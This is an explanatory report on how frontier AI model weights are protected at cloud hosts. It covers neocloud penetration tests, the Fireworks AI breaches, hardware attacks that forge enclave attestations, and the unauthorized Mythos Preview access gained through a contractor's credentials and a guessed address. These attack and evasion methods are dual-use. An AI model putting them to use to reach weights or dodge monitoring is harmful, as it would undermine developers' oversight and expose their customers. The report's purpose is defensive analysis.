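*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests run between April and July on 32 clusters, or groups of connected machines, from 25 providers. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The testers started with an ordinary customer's account and machines. They compared the installed software with public lists of unsafe versions and looked for settings that let them see other customers. They sometimes wrote a test program to confirm that a flaw could be exploited. They found no new flaws, but known ones were enough, and some of those had been public for more than three years.

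The tests therefore measure whether a provider can stop roughly the attacks that RAND's SL2 is meant to stop, which are moderate attempts by professionals. A provider that fails them can't support a claim that it would stop criminal syndicates either, and one that passes might still be breached by an attacker who has discovered a new flaw.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research and rates these clouds under the name ClusterMAX, and the article is partly a preview of the next ratings. The article doesn't name the providers behind the isolation failures, so outsiders cannot check its account with them. It names Microsoft's Azure, but only for running an outdated chip driver. It also doesn't give the number of the 25 providers that had each weakness, so the "most" in its title is hard to verify. The providers knew that SemiAnalysis would rate them, which should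 have made them look better than usual, but one blamed a missing security key on its rush to hand over the machines.

The table lists the main kinds of weakness. The last column is an inference about a developer that rents whole machines instead of sharing them.

| Weakness | What the testers could reach | Would renting whole machines help? |
|---|---|---|
| Containers, a light form of separation between programs, as the main barrier on a shared machine | Full control of the virtual machine underneath | Yes, because there are no neighbours on the machine |
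| Shared control software for several customers' clusters | Other customers' workspace names and hardware details, and in one case the ability to run code on another account's machines | Yes, if the developer runs its own control software |
| Wrong or missing keys on the network that links the servers | A list of 532 names on one network and 80 machines on another | Not by itself, because customers may still share the network |
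| One monitoring system for all customers | Every customer's logs and usage figures | Only if the provider stops collecting the developer's logs there |
| A customer's access to the small computer inside the network card | A route to the controls that keep customers apart | No, because a previous customer's changes can survive when the provider wipes the server |

The article's detailed results on containers are more limited than its opening summary, which mentions breaking out of both containers and virtual machines. The testers got out of a container at several providers and then stopped at the virtual machine around it, which may well have held.

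### Several weaknesses at one provider

One provider made several of these mistakes together. It sold customers what looked like separate clusters but ran them on shared machines with shared control software, contrary to the guidance in the product's documentation. The testers could see details of other customers' workspaces. They then found that the software was more than two years out of date, that the network did not properly block connections between customers by default, and that anyone on the internet could reach a management service on every machine.

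Together, the faults offered three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials and run code on that customer's machines, though each fault might seem minor alone. The testers got one of the three working in an afternoon, attacking only a second account that the provider had given them for the demonstration.

Their real neighbours included a prominent company that runs open models for the public, partly through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such companies. An attacker could have read its customers' prompts and possibly changed the answers. The testers don't report looking for weights, and an open model's weights are public. But an attacker who controls a machine can usually access the weights of any model running on it. If a closed model had been running there, the delegated claim about this provider would have been false for as long as the faults lasted.

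### Whose data was exposed, and how providers reacted

Across all the tests, Nanos and colleagues say they exposed information about banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutions, AI labs and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. The mention of the intelligence agency makes the finding sound worse than it probably was. The agency comes up in the account of a shared monitoring system, where the provider separated customers only in the display, so the access key behind the testers' own dashboard could read every customer's figures.

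This data included how busy the chips were, how full each directory was, what projects were called and how many requests a model received. A thief could use it to learn which machines were running a large model and where the biggest files were, though it did not include any model's weights.

SemiAnalysis told every provider what it had found and gave each one 90 days. The provider in the intelligence agency's case fixed the problem within a week, while the one with the shared clusters took a few months and several reminders. Some providers answered slowly, not at all, or with hostility, and SemiAnalysis then told their customers and investors. A company with less influence over buyers might not have got these providers to act. By publication, every provider had either let the testers verify a fix or confirmed one in writing, in which case the only evidence is the provider's word.

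The slow repairs also matter for any claim that covers a whole year. Only a handful of the neoclouds tested had an automated way to track new security notices. Most updated their software on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often, so an attacker can study a published flaw before the next update.

### What frontier labs rent

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that now rent chips from neoclouds. They say that frontier labs rent whole machines, insist on checking every connection wherever it comes from, and generally limit the operator to read-only access. If so, the failures to isolate customers sharing a machine are weak evidence about the security of frontier weights. But they describe general practice and do not document any particular lab's contract or set-up.

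The table suggests that some of the weaknesses could still affect a lab that rents this way. At one provider, a single key belonging to the provider gave full control of every machine in the cluster, the kind of access Habryka worried about at Anthropic's hosts. A thief only needs to read the weights to steal them. "Read-only access" presumably means that the operator can see whether the machines are healthy but not the files on them. Anyone arguing that the weights are secure would need to specify exactly what the operator can read.

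### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models for other companies and lets them train their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July 2026. On 6 October it discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials.

In its first bulletin, Fireworks said the intruder had reached passwords and keys that a limited number of customers had stored for testing models, and that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) recounts that the company corrected this a month later, on 9 November, saying the intruder had also reached billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and "incomplete model weights".

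The word "incomplete" is ambiguous. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the update, translates it as "unfinished", which would suggest versions saved partway through training. The word could also mean that the intruder got only some of the files. An unfinished model may run well, which would make it much more useful than half a model. RAND had listed leftover training versions among the copies that developers forget to protect, so a security argument ought to cover the loss under either reading.

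By then Fireworks had suffered another breach, which began at a supplier. According to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), attackers breached an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines on 23 October. The next day the intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the attackers took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion on the same day.

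A developer whose security argument included Fireworks as one of its hosts might have examined the production systems that served its model and found them sound. But the intruder came in through research machines in another company's data centre. The developer would probably have had no contract with that company and might never have heard of it. The sub-claim about Fireworks would in effect have been two claims, one about Fireworks and one about its supplier. The draft SL5 standard's rule on subcontractors is meant to close this gap.

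Hosts' own suppliers can quickly add to the number of organisations that have to be secure. If a developer has three hosts, and each has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, the total risk is about 3%. If each host also relies on three suppliers that could reach the weights, each with the same 1% chance, there are 12 organisations and the total risk is about 11%. These percentages are invented, and many suppliers will have no route to the weights, but the developer can leave a supplier out of the count only if it knows that the supplier has no such route.

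### What happened to Fireworks' customers

Several customers traced incidents to Fireworks, although David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alarms never went off, probably because the attacker's activity looked like Fireworks' normal work.

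A developer that monitors access to its weights could have the same blind spot. If the host's account reads the files every time it loads the model, a thief who takes over that account may not stand out.

The attacker got into Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it, and Uber heard about it on 9 October. Two days is fairly prompt by ordinary standards, but it is long enough to copy about two terabytes over a 100-megabit connection, so a developer that relied on its host for warning could have a whole model stolen before it heard. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, did not hear until 6 November that the attackers might have reached its customers' data. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

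The damage spread further at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from Cursor's coding agents, and some of those records contained credentials. On 29 October, the attacker used one of these credentials to put a tampered copy of an Anthropic extension in Cursor's marketplace, which exposed up to 5,000 developers, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). A thief can therefore steal something other than the weights from a host, such as a key, and later use it to reach them. A developer would have to list the keys as well as the files it has given each host.

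Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that steals access to AI models and resells it. Such groups want computing that someone else pays for and have no obvious need for a copy of the weights, but here they reached some. Almost every published claim about weight security covers criminal groups, so a developer with weights in those accounts could not have dismissed the incident as the work of a state.

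### Three providers that did not know

The security company Dragos found more compromised hosts by planting bait. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each prompt contained a unique web link and working login keys for empty cloud accounts. Nobody had an honest reason to use the keys, so if someone did, the researchers knew that a person or program had read that prompt.

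*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos used secrets planted in its prompts to detect attackers inside three companies that run AI models for others. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and began trying some of the planted keys within hours. At the other two companies, some of the stolen requests carried a setting that tells the provider not to keep them.

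Dragos did not name the three providers. OpenRouter removed three providers from its service soon afterwards, but they may not be the same ones. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter says only that it acted on its own investigations, and it had not named the removed companies by 1 December. The document links to notices from three providers, including one from Together about prompts that leaked in June and July. Together was also the only neocloud SemiAnalysis knew of that paid outsiders for reporting flaws, and a company that looks for problems may be more likely to find and admit them.

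The attackers took prompts. Systems that receive or record customers' requests may be separate from those that store the weights, so the findings do not show that anyone could have copied a model. They are more damaging to another part of the argument that weights are secure, the assumption that a host would notice an intrusion and report it. That assumption was wrong for these three hosts. Three is a minimum count, because the bait detects only thieves who use what they steal. It would not have detected someone who copied weights and ignored the prompts.

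A developer could try the method as an ordinary customer without asking the host's permission, which is an advantage over audits. The developer would learn something about the host's security in general, but not whether its own weights were safe. The closest equivalent for weights is a fingerprint, which helps only after a stolen copy turns up.

Dragos also found that requests often pass through more companies than the customer realises. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article from the privacy site anoni.net, relays Dragos's warning that every company along the way can read the whole prompt and response. OpenRouter is now checking network routes to find providers that forward requests to others. Even OpenRouter, whose business is routing requests, has to investigate where they go, so a model developer shouldn't assume that its own list of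 hosts is complete.

### Microsoft's signing key

The largest cloud companies have far more security staff than a neocloud, and many developers treat them as the safe choice. The best-documented reason for caution is the Storm-0558 attack of 2023, which RAND used to illustrate a flaw that customers could not fix. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, published its review of the attack in April 2024.

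The intruders, whom the board linked to the Chinese government, forged login tokens, which identify a user to other systems. They signed the tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier, but it stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after the manual process caused an outage. Because of a separate flaw, business and government email systems also accepted tokens signed with this key.

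The board found that the intruders had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs for which it paid extra. Microsoft could not establish how or when the intruders had obtained the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It noted that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked.

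Microsoft's cloud had the usual security certificates throughout, so a developer could have cited a genuine audit report in support of a false claim. A developer whose argument excluded state attackers could correctly say that the theft by these intruders fell outside its scope. But it would be harder to argue that only a state could have exploited an old key and a missing check, because nobody knows how the key got out. The known intrusions were into email, and there is no public evidence that anyone used the forged passes to reach AI models.

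A flaw found in 2025 came closer to where a developer might keep weights. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, discovered that Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organisations, failed to check properly which customer a certain kind of internal access token belonged to. He could have made himself an administrator of almost any customer's directory, and from there taken control of what the customer stored in Azure. Microsoft responded much better than it had in 2023. It fixed the flaw within days of his report in July and said it had found no sign of abuse. But even a customer that had secured its own account perfectly could have been exposed until an outsider happened to find the flaw.

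### Whether anyone has taken frontier weights this way

No public report shows that attackers have taken a frontier model's weights by breaking into a cloud host. The closest case is the breach of the host Fireworks, in which an outsider reached some customers' weights. Fireworks has not identified the customers or the models, and public accounts do not make clear whether the intruder copied the weights or only had access to them.

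The lack of known thefts is some evidence of security, because frontier weights have been in commercial clouds for years and many people want them. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely victims are to notice a theft and announce it. If they would do so half the time, a single theft would have an even chance of going unreported. Dragos's three providers had not noticed intruders in their systems, and Fireworks took a month to report that anyone had reached model weights. A competitor that stole a model would also keep quiet about it.

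## Running a model on machines whose owner is not trusted

A host cannot warn the developer about an intruder it has not noticed, like the three that Dragos caught. Confidential computing lets developers depend less on the host to notice intruders. The developer gives the host encrypted weights. Only a protected part of the machine can decrypt them, and the host's own software cannot read that part.

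Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and on the network, but a computer must decrypt them to answer a prompt. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for large models. The weights must therefore be readable somewhere while the model runs, and confidential computing uses hardware to restrict where they can be read.

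The paper gives a reference design for running a model this way. The design assumes that the attacker controls the host's storage and network, and everything on the machine outside the protected part. It treats the host as a possible thief, whatever the host's intentions.

### How the design works

Engineers call the protected part an enclave. The hardware prevents the operating system from accessing the enclave's memory, switches off debugging tools, and can sign a statement identifying the software running inside.

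1. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them to the host's storage. It leaves the decryption key with a key service, a program that releases keys only when a request meets set conditions.
2. The host starts the enclave and loads a program into it. The program contains no secrets, so both companies can inspect it. Its job is to fetch a model, decrypt it and run it.
3. The hardware computes hashes of the loaded software, short codes that change if anyone alters the software. It then signs an attestation, a statement containing the hashes and a public key that the enclave has just created.
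4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The reply crosses the host's network, but only the enclave can open it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and loads the model onto the AI chip.
6. Prompts enter and answers leave through one predefined tunnel, which is also the enclave's only route to the storage and the key service.

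If a technician at the host changes the program to save a copy of the weights, the hashes no longer match and the key service rejects the request. An intruder who reaches the storage finds only encrypted files, which may become readable if the key leaks later.

The tunnel connects to very few places, but it can carry a lot of data. It may have to let a terabyte of encrypted weights in, so a faulty program could send a terabyte of decrypted weights out. The developer has to be sure the program works correctly or cap outgoing data separately.

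Loading the weights onto the AI chip is a weak point because the chip is separate from the computer's main processor, the CPU. If the AI chip has its own enclave, as some do, the CPU's enclave can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them before sending them to the chip, but the weights are safe only if both enclaves are secure. If the AI chip has no enclave, the host can attach it to the CPU's enclave. The weights then travel to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight".

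The developer also has to decide where to run the key service. The easiest place is the developer's own account with the host, since large clouds already offer such services. But the host could then use the service to decrypt the weights, and so could a thief who took over the developer's administrator account and rewrote the conditions for releasing the key. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids both problems, but the developer has to build it securely and make sure it checks attestations correctly.

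The key service can also run inside the enclave, so the key never leaves it. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It is awkward with some current enclaves, which have no permanent storage for the key.

The developer should log each release of the key, wherever the service runs. If the developer controls the service, it can check the log to see how many enclaves have opened its weights, and when, without asking the host. For a particularly dangerous model, it can keep the service offline except when an enclave needs the key.

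### Whom the developer still has to trust

The design prevents the host's ordinary administrators from reading the weights, but some other people and companies can still read them.

| Who | What could go wrong | What the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the CPU and the AI chip | A flaw exposes the enclave's memory, or a stolen signing key lets a thief forge attestations | Published flaws and fixes, but little of the internal design |
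| Whoever runs the key service | The service releases the key to the wrong program | The release conditions and the log |
| Authors of the program in the enclave | The program leaks the weights, by mistake or on purpose | The source code |
| Suppliers of its software libraries and build tools | Someone hides malicious code in a part that the authors did not write | Some of the code; it can also use fewer outside parts |
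| People who can open the server | They attach equipment to it | The host's records, if the host shares them |
| The developer's own staff | They keep an unencrypted copy elsewhere | Its own storage |

The running program might differ from its source code, so reading the code is not enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that always produces an identical file from the same code. The developer and the host can each build the program and compare the results. The key service must also refuse old versions with known flaws, or an attacker could load one and exploit it.

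*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of the enclave in Nvidia's AI chips, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to examine. A developer therefore has to rely on Nvidia's own claims about much of how it works.

Sometimes the hardware maker is also the host. Amazon isolates enclaves with its own Nitro system, so a developer that uses it must still trust Amazon, though now mainly to have engineered the system correctly. Amazon promises in its service terms that its operators have no access, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. The review is better evidence than a promise alone, but it doesn't make the developer independent of Amazon.

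The design covers only running a finished model. Training usually leaves unencrypted weights on the developer's machines, and a thief who obtained a forgotten backup from there could still use it.

### Attacks by someone who can reach the machine

From autumn 2025 to September 2026, researchers published four attacks that require someone to attach a small device to a server. They affect three widely used products: Intel's SGX, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. SGX protects individual programs, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share one physical server.

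| Attack | Products affected | Cost of the device | Result | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Extracted protected data | Intel and AMD: outside their threat model |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | Broke the enclave's protection | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys, including Intel keys behind attestations | Intel: out of scope. AMD: out of scope, no fix planned |
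| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | Read protected memory and forged attestations on TDX | The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing |

The price for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop it. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 covering both Battering RAM and WireTap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who built their equipment from second-hand parts, report in *TEE.fail* (2026) that earlier work put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) excludes labour and research from its $159 figure. The researchers have published their designs, so the next team will not have to repeat the research.

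Forged attestations are especially dangerous for weights, because the key service uses attestations to decide who gets the key. DDRop showed that an attacker's virtual machine can pass as a trusted one on Intel TDX. An optional, stronger mode of TDX stops the attacker from reading other customers' memory but does not prevent this forgery.

TEE.fail had already shown that the problem extends to AI chips. Chuang and colleagues passed the attestation check for Nvidia's enclaves while running the work unprotected. They forged the evidence from the CPU side and could present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, so they did not have to defeat the Nvidia chip.

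An attacker can use the keys from one compromised server to sign false statements for other machines. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor therefore depends on the physical security of every such processor, including those that neither the developer nor its host knows about. A thief elsewhere would still have to obtain the encrypted files and reach the key service. Chuang and colleagues recommend, among other defences, accepting only processors on a list, which makes such a theft harder but does not protect against a host whose own servers are on the list.

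Intel and AMD did not promise protection against these attacks. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that both companies considered Battering RAM outside the threats they design for. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for the later TEE.fail attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD plans no mitigation. Excluding such attacks is reasonable for a customer that trusts its cloud company to guard the building, but it is little help to a developer that wants protection from the cloud company itself.

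Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it could not fix the memory encryption with a software update. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, far too little for a large model. The server version supports up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that a proper fix requires changes to the processor and that waiting for one is not realistic.

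These attacks require physical access to the right server. That rules out most criminals on the internet, and a guarded data centre may rule out many of the rest. But the visit can be short. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes an account of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. DDRop requires one brief visit, after which the attacker does everything in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a rogue technician could install the device, or that someone could plant it before the server is delivered. The executive in Habryka's argument could easily arrange such a visit.

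### Attacks that need no visit

Other attacks work through software alone, and several published in 2026 affect AMD. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret at the root of attestation from AMD's Milan generation of server processors. *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to extract data from AMD's protected virtual machines.

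These flaws are exploited through software on the host, which SEV-SNP is designed to resist, so AMD cannot dismiss them as physical attacks. An outsider who had broken into the host could also use them remotely. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, so the danger depends partly on how soon the host installs them. Most of the neoclouds in SemiAnalysis's tests were slow to do so.

Attestation also has a more basic limit, which is that it identifies software but not where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one. His team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected the system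 Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

The Pattern Labs design may be less exposed to diversion, because the key service encrypts its reply for the enclave named in the attestation. This would still not establish whether that enclave was in a guarded data center or in a thief's possession.

### Which chips support it, and what it costs

Nvidia introduced enclaves for its AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended them to the newer Blackwell generation, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, wrote some time after November 2025 that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet have enclaves. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Nvidia chips, so it could not have offered the same hardware protection on all of them,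 and a thief would target the least protected chips.

For years, the usual objection to confidential computing was that it slowed everything down. Recent measurements make this much less persuasive.

| Hardware and task | Cost in speed |
|---|---|
| Intel CPUs running Llama 2 models | Under 10% of throughput; under 20% more delay |
| Nvidia H100 running a model | 4–8% of throughput |
| Nvidia B200 running a model, well configured | About 1–3% |
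| Nvidia B200 running a model, with standard software | 30–40% |
| Eight B200s training a model | 10–13% |

The figures for Intel CPUs and the H100 come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the B200, a Blackwell chip, by running the same work on the same server with the protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, so they have an incentive to report low overhead, but they also published the unflattering results.

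The difference between 3% and 40% comes mostly from how the software sends instructions to the chip. Each instruction from the CPU passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test that sent about 181 instructions for each step of generating text. With protection on, a step took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded all the instructions in advance and sent them as one batch, a step took only 4% longer.

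If these percentages are lost throughput, a developer that loses 3% needs about 3% more chips to serve the same customers, while one that loses 40% needs 67% more. A developer with good engineers should stay near the lower figure. One that rents a standard set-up from a small host might lose much more, and would then be tempted to switch the protection off.

The measurements cover only single servers and models of up to 397 billion parameters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the biggest models at up to a few trillion. Eight B200s together have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with three trillion parameters would not quite fit, even at four bits per parameter, and would need more than one server. Asad and Grunseid say that moving data between servers is harder under confidential computing, but they did not measure the overhead.

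### Who says they use it

No developer appears to have said publicly that it protects a frontier model's weights from its hosts in this way. The joint paper does not say that Anthropic serves Claude with the design, and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents it as a step toward future deployments. Neither the ten controls in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report nor its published requirements for partners mention confidential computing, though the company has withheld some details of its security.

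In *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong user thought Anthropic was probably building such a system, and was about 70% confident that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch one by mid-2027. This was an outsider's guess, mainly about privacy for users.

Privacy is also the stated purpose of the products already on sale. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service that hides customers' prompts and responses from whoever operates the machines. Google Cloud offers tools that check a server's attestation before sending it a prompt. Cohere runs its model inside an enclave, so the weights probably get some protection too, but a developer making a security argument would want that stated. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that Intel also checks the attestations, so when the enclave runs on an Intel processor, the same company makes the hardware and vouches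 for it.

### What the developer now delegates

Without confidential computing, the delegated claim about a host is roughly that its staff will not take the weights and that it will keep everyone else out. With it, the developer can make a narrower claim:

*Nobody who controls the host's software can read the weights, provided that the named processors and AI chips have no unfixed flaw that software can exploit, and that nobody has tampered with the servers.*

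The condition about flaws concerns products that thousands of other customers use. Researchers attack these products and publish their findings, so the developer can follow the evidence without asking the host. This is better than an auditor's report that the host supplied. The claim is also easier to refute, since one new attack on a named processor can do so overnight.

The condition about tampering still depends on the host's conduct, because the host guards the building, takes delivery of the servers and decides who repairs them. The developer needs less evidence than before, mostly records of who opened which machine. But the host keeps those records, so they are weak evidence if the host is the suspected thief.

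Some invented numbers show how much this could be worth. In the dispute over Anthropic's hosts, 2,500 people with a 0.01% chance each of stealing the weights in a year gave a total risk of about 22%. Suppose the enclave works and only 100 of them can open a server. The risk falls to about 1%. Now add a 10% chance that a software flaw disables the protection for the whole year and puts the risk back at 22%:

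0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 22% ≈ 3.1%

More than two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the flaw, even though such a flaw probably won't occur. If the developer could move its model to unaffected hardware within a month, the total risk would be about 1.2%. The developer would need spare chips of another make, already set up and approved. The month would begin when the first attacker learned of the flaw, which may be long before the chip maker learns of it.

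## Giving outsiders access without giving them the weights

A developer can let outsiders use a model without sending them a copy. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered good enough at hacking to be dangerous. A limited group of organisations could send the model requests but did not receive its weights. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly began using it too.

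### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic offered the preview through a programme called Project Glasswing so that members could find and fix flaws in their own software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists the members as eight large companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, gives the total as 40.

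Bloomberg reported the access in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, about two weeks after the announcement. Its source was one anonymous person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. According to this account, a member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that member's credentials. To find the model, the group made an "educated guess" at its web address based on how Anthropic had named the addresses of other models, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*. Details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, helped with the guess.

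If this is right, a working login and the correct address were enough to reach Mythos Preview. Either the contractor was supposed to be testing the model, or nothing checked whether its account was allowed to use it. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would fit the second explanation.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model through "one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no breach outside that environment. Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the vendor's identity was still unclear the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the unauthorized group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it.

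Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate account of what it found. But its August risk report describes an April incident in which data-labelling contractors obtained an API key, and this is probably the same one. The month, the two weeks of access and the access to other models all match. The break-in matches less well, since the press described a contractor that evaluates models and a guessed address, while the risk report describes a flaw in a data collection platform. If there was only one incident, Anthropic found that nobody had reached the weights, and it ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. If there were two, it is not publicly known how the forum's access ended.

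### What the developer keeps, and what it can still lose

A developer that keeps the weights can withdraw a model from everyone at once, which Meta could not do with LLaMA once the files were on a torrent. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic suspended both models in June to comply with a government order. The developer can also choose who has access. Constantin (2026) found in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept the Mythos preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off.

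The people in the forum also could not retrain the model to remove its restrictions, as a thief with the weights could. Any filters Anthropic had put around the preview presumably still applied to them.

The developer can also log requests, but a log helps only if somebody notices something odd in it. The forum's members had valid credentials and reportedly avoided offensive hacking so that nobody would notice them, which worked for about two weeks.

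Some customers do not want the developer to keep any log. According to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic introduced a system for businesses in September 2026 that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. Such monitoring may catch a dangerous request as it arrives, but a developer that keeps no prompts will have much less to examine if it learns two weeks later that an unauthorized person was using an account.

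Keeping the weights did not protect Anthropic from a careless or dishonest vendor. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". The arithmetic supports him. If 2,000 people have working credentials and each has a 0.1% chance of sharing or losing them, the chance of at least one failure is 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was the forum's success. The forum had a contractor among its members, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have needed to find one.

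The leak apparently came through a contractor working for Anthropic, not from the approved companies, so vetting Apple and Google more carefully would have made no difference. SiliconANGLE also mentions reports that the US National Security Agency and the government's AI testing centre had access. A developer that wants to know who can use its model therefore has to count its own suppliers and government users as well as its customers.

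Anthropic's rule about who could use the model failed on the first day, but its arrangement for keeping the weights away from users worked, as far as anyone has reported. Ram Varadarajan, who runs a company that sells tools for deceiving intruders, was therefore only partly fair to Anthropic when he told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture".

A claim that only approved people can use the model would have been false from the start, even though this incident would not have disproved a claim that no outsider will obtain the weights. A developer that protects its weights because the model is dangerous needs both claims, since two weeks with a borrowed login may be long enough to do the harm the developer fears.

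### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators need more access to a model than ordinary customers do. These evaluators include non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. They look for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and for ways around a model's safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access evaluators may receive into three levels.

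Before a model picks each token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally to produce those scores. Gradients show how a small change to each weight would change the result.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information that comes with it | Main security concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the safety filters off or with a version trained without refusals | Minimal | Misuse of an unprotected version |
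| AL2, grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune the model on chosen data | Substantial | Clues to the architecture; leaked methods for defeating safeguards |
| AL3, white-box | Also see and change all activations, use gradients, and fine-tune with a custom training objective | Comprehensive | Reverse engineering, possibly of the weights |

White-box access doesn't require giving an evaluator a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Because the access level only describes what an evaluator can do with the model, a weight-security argument has to establish separately where the weights are stored.

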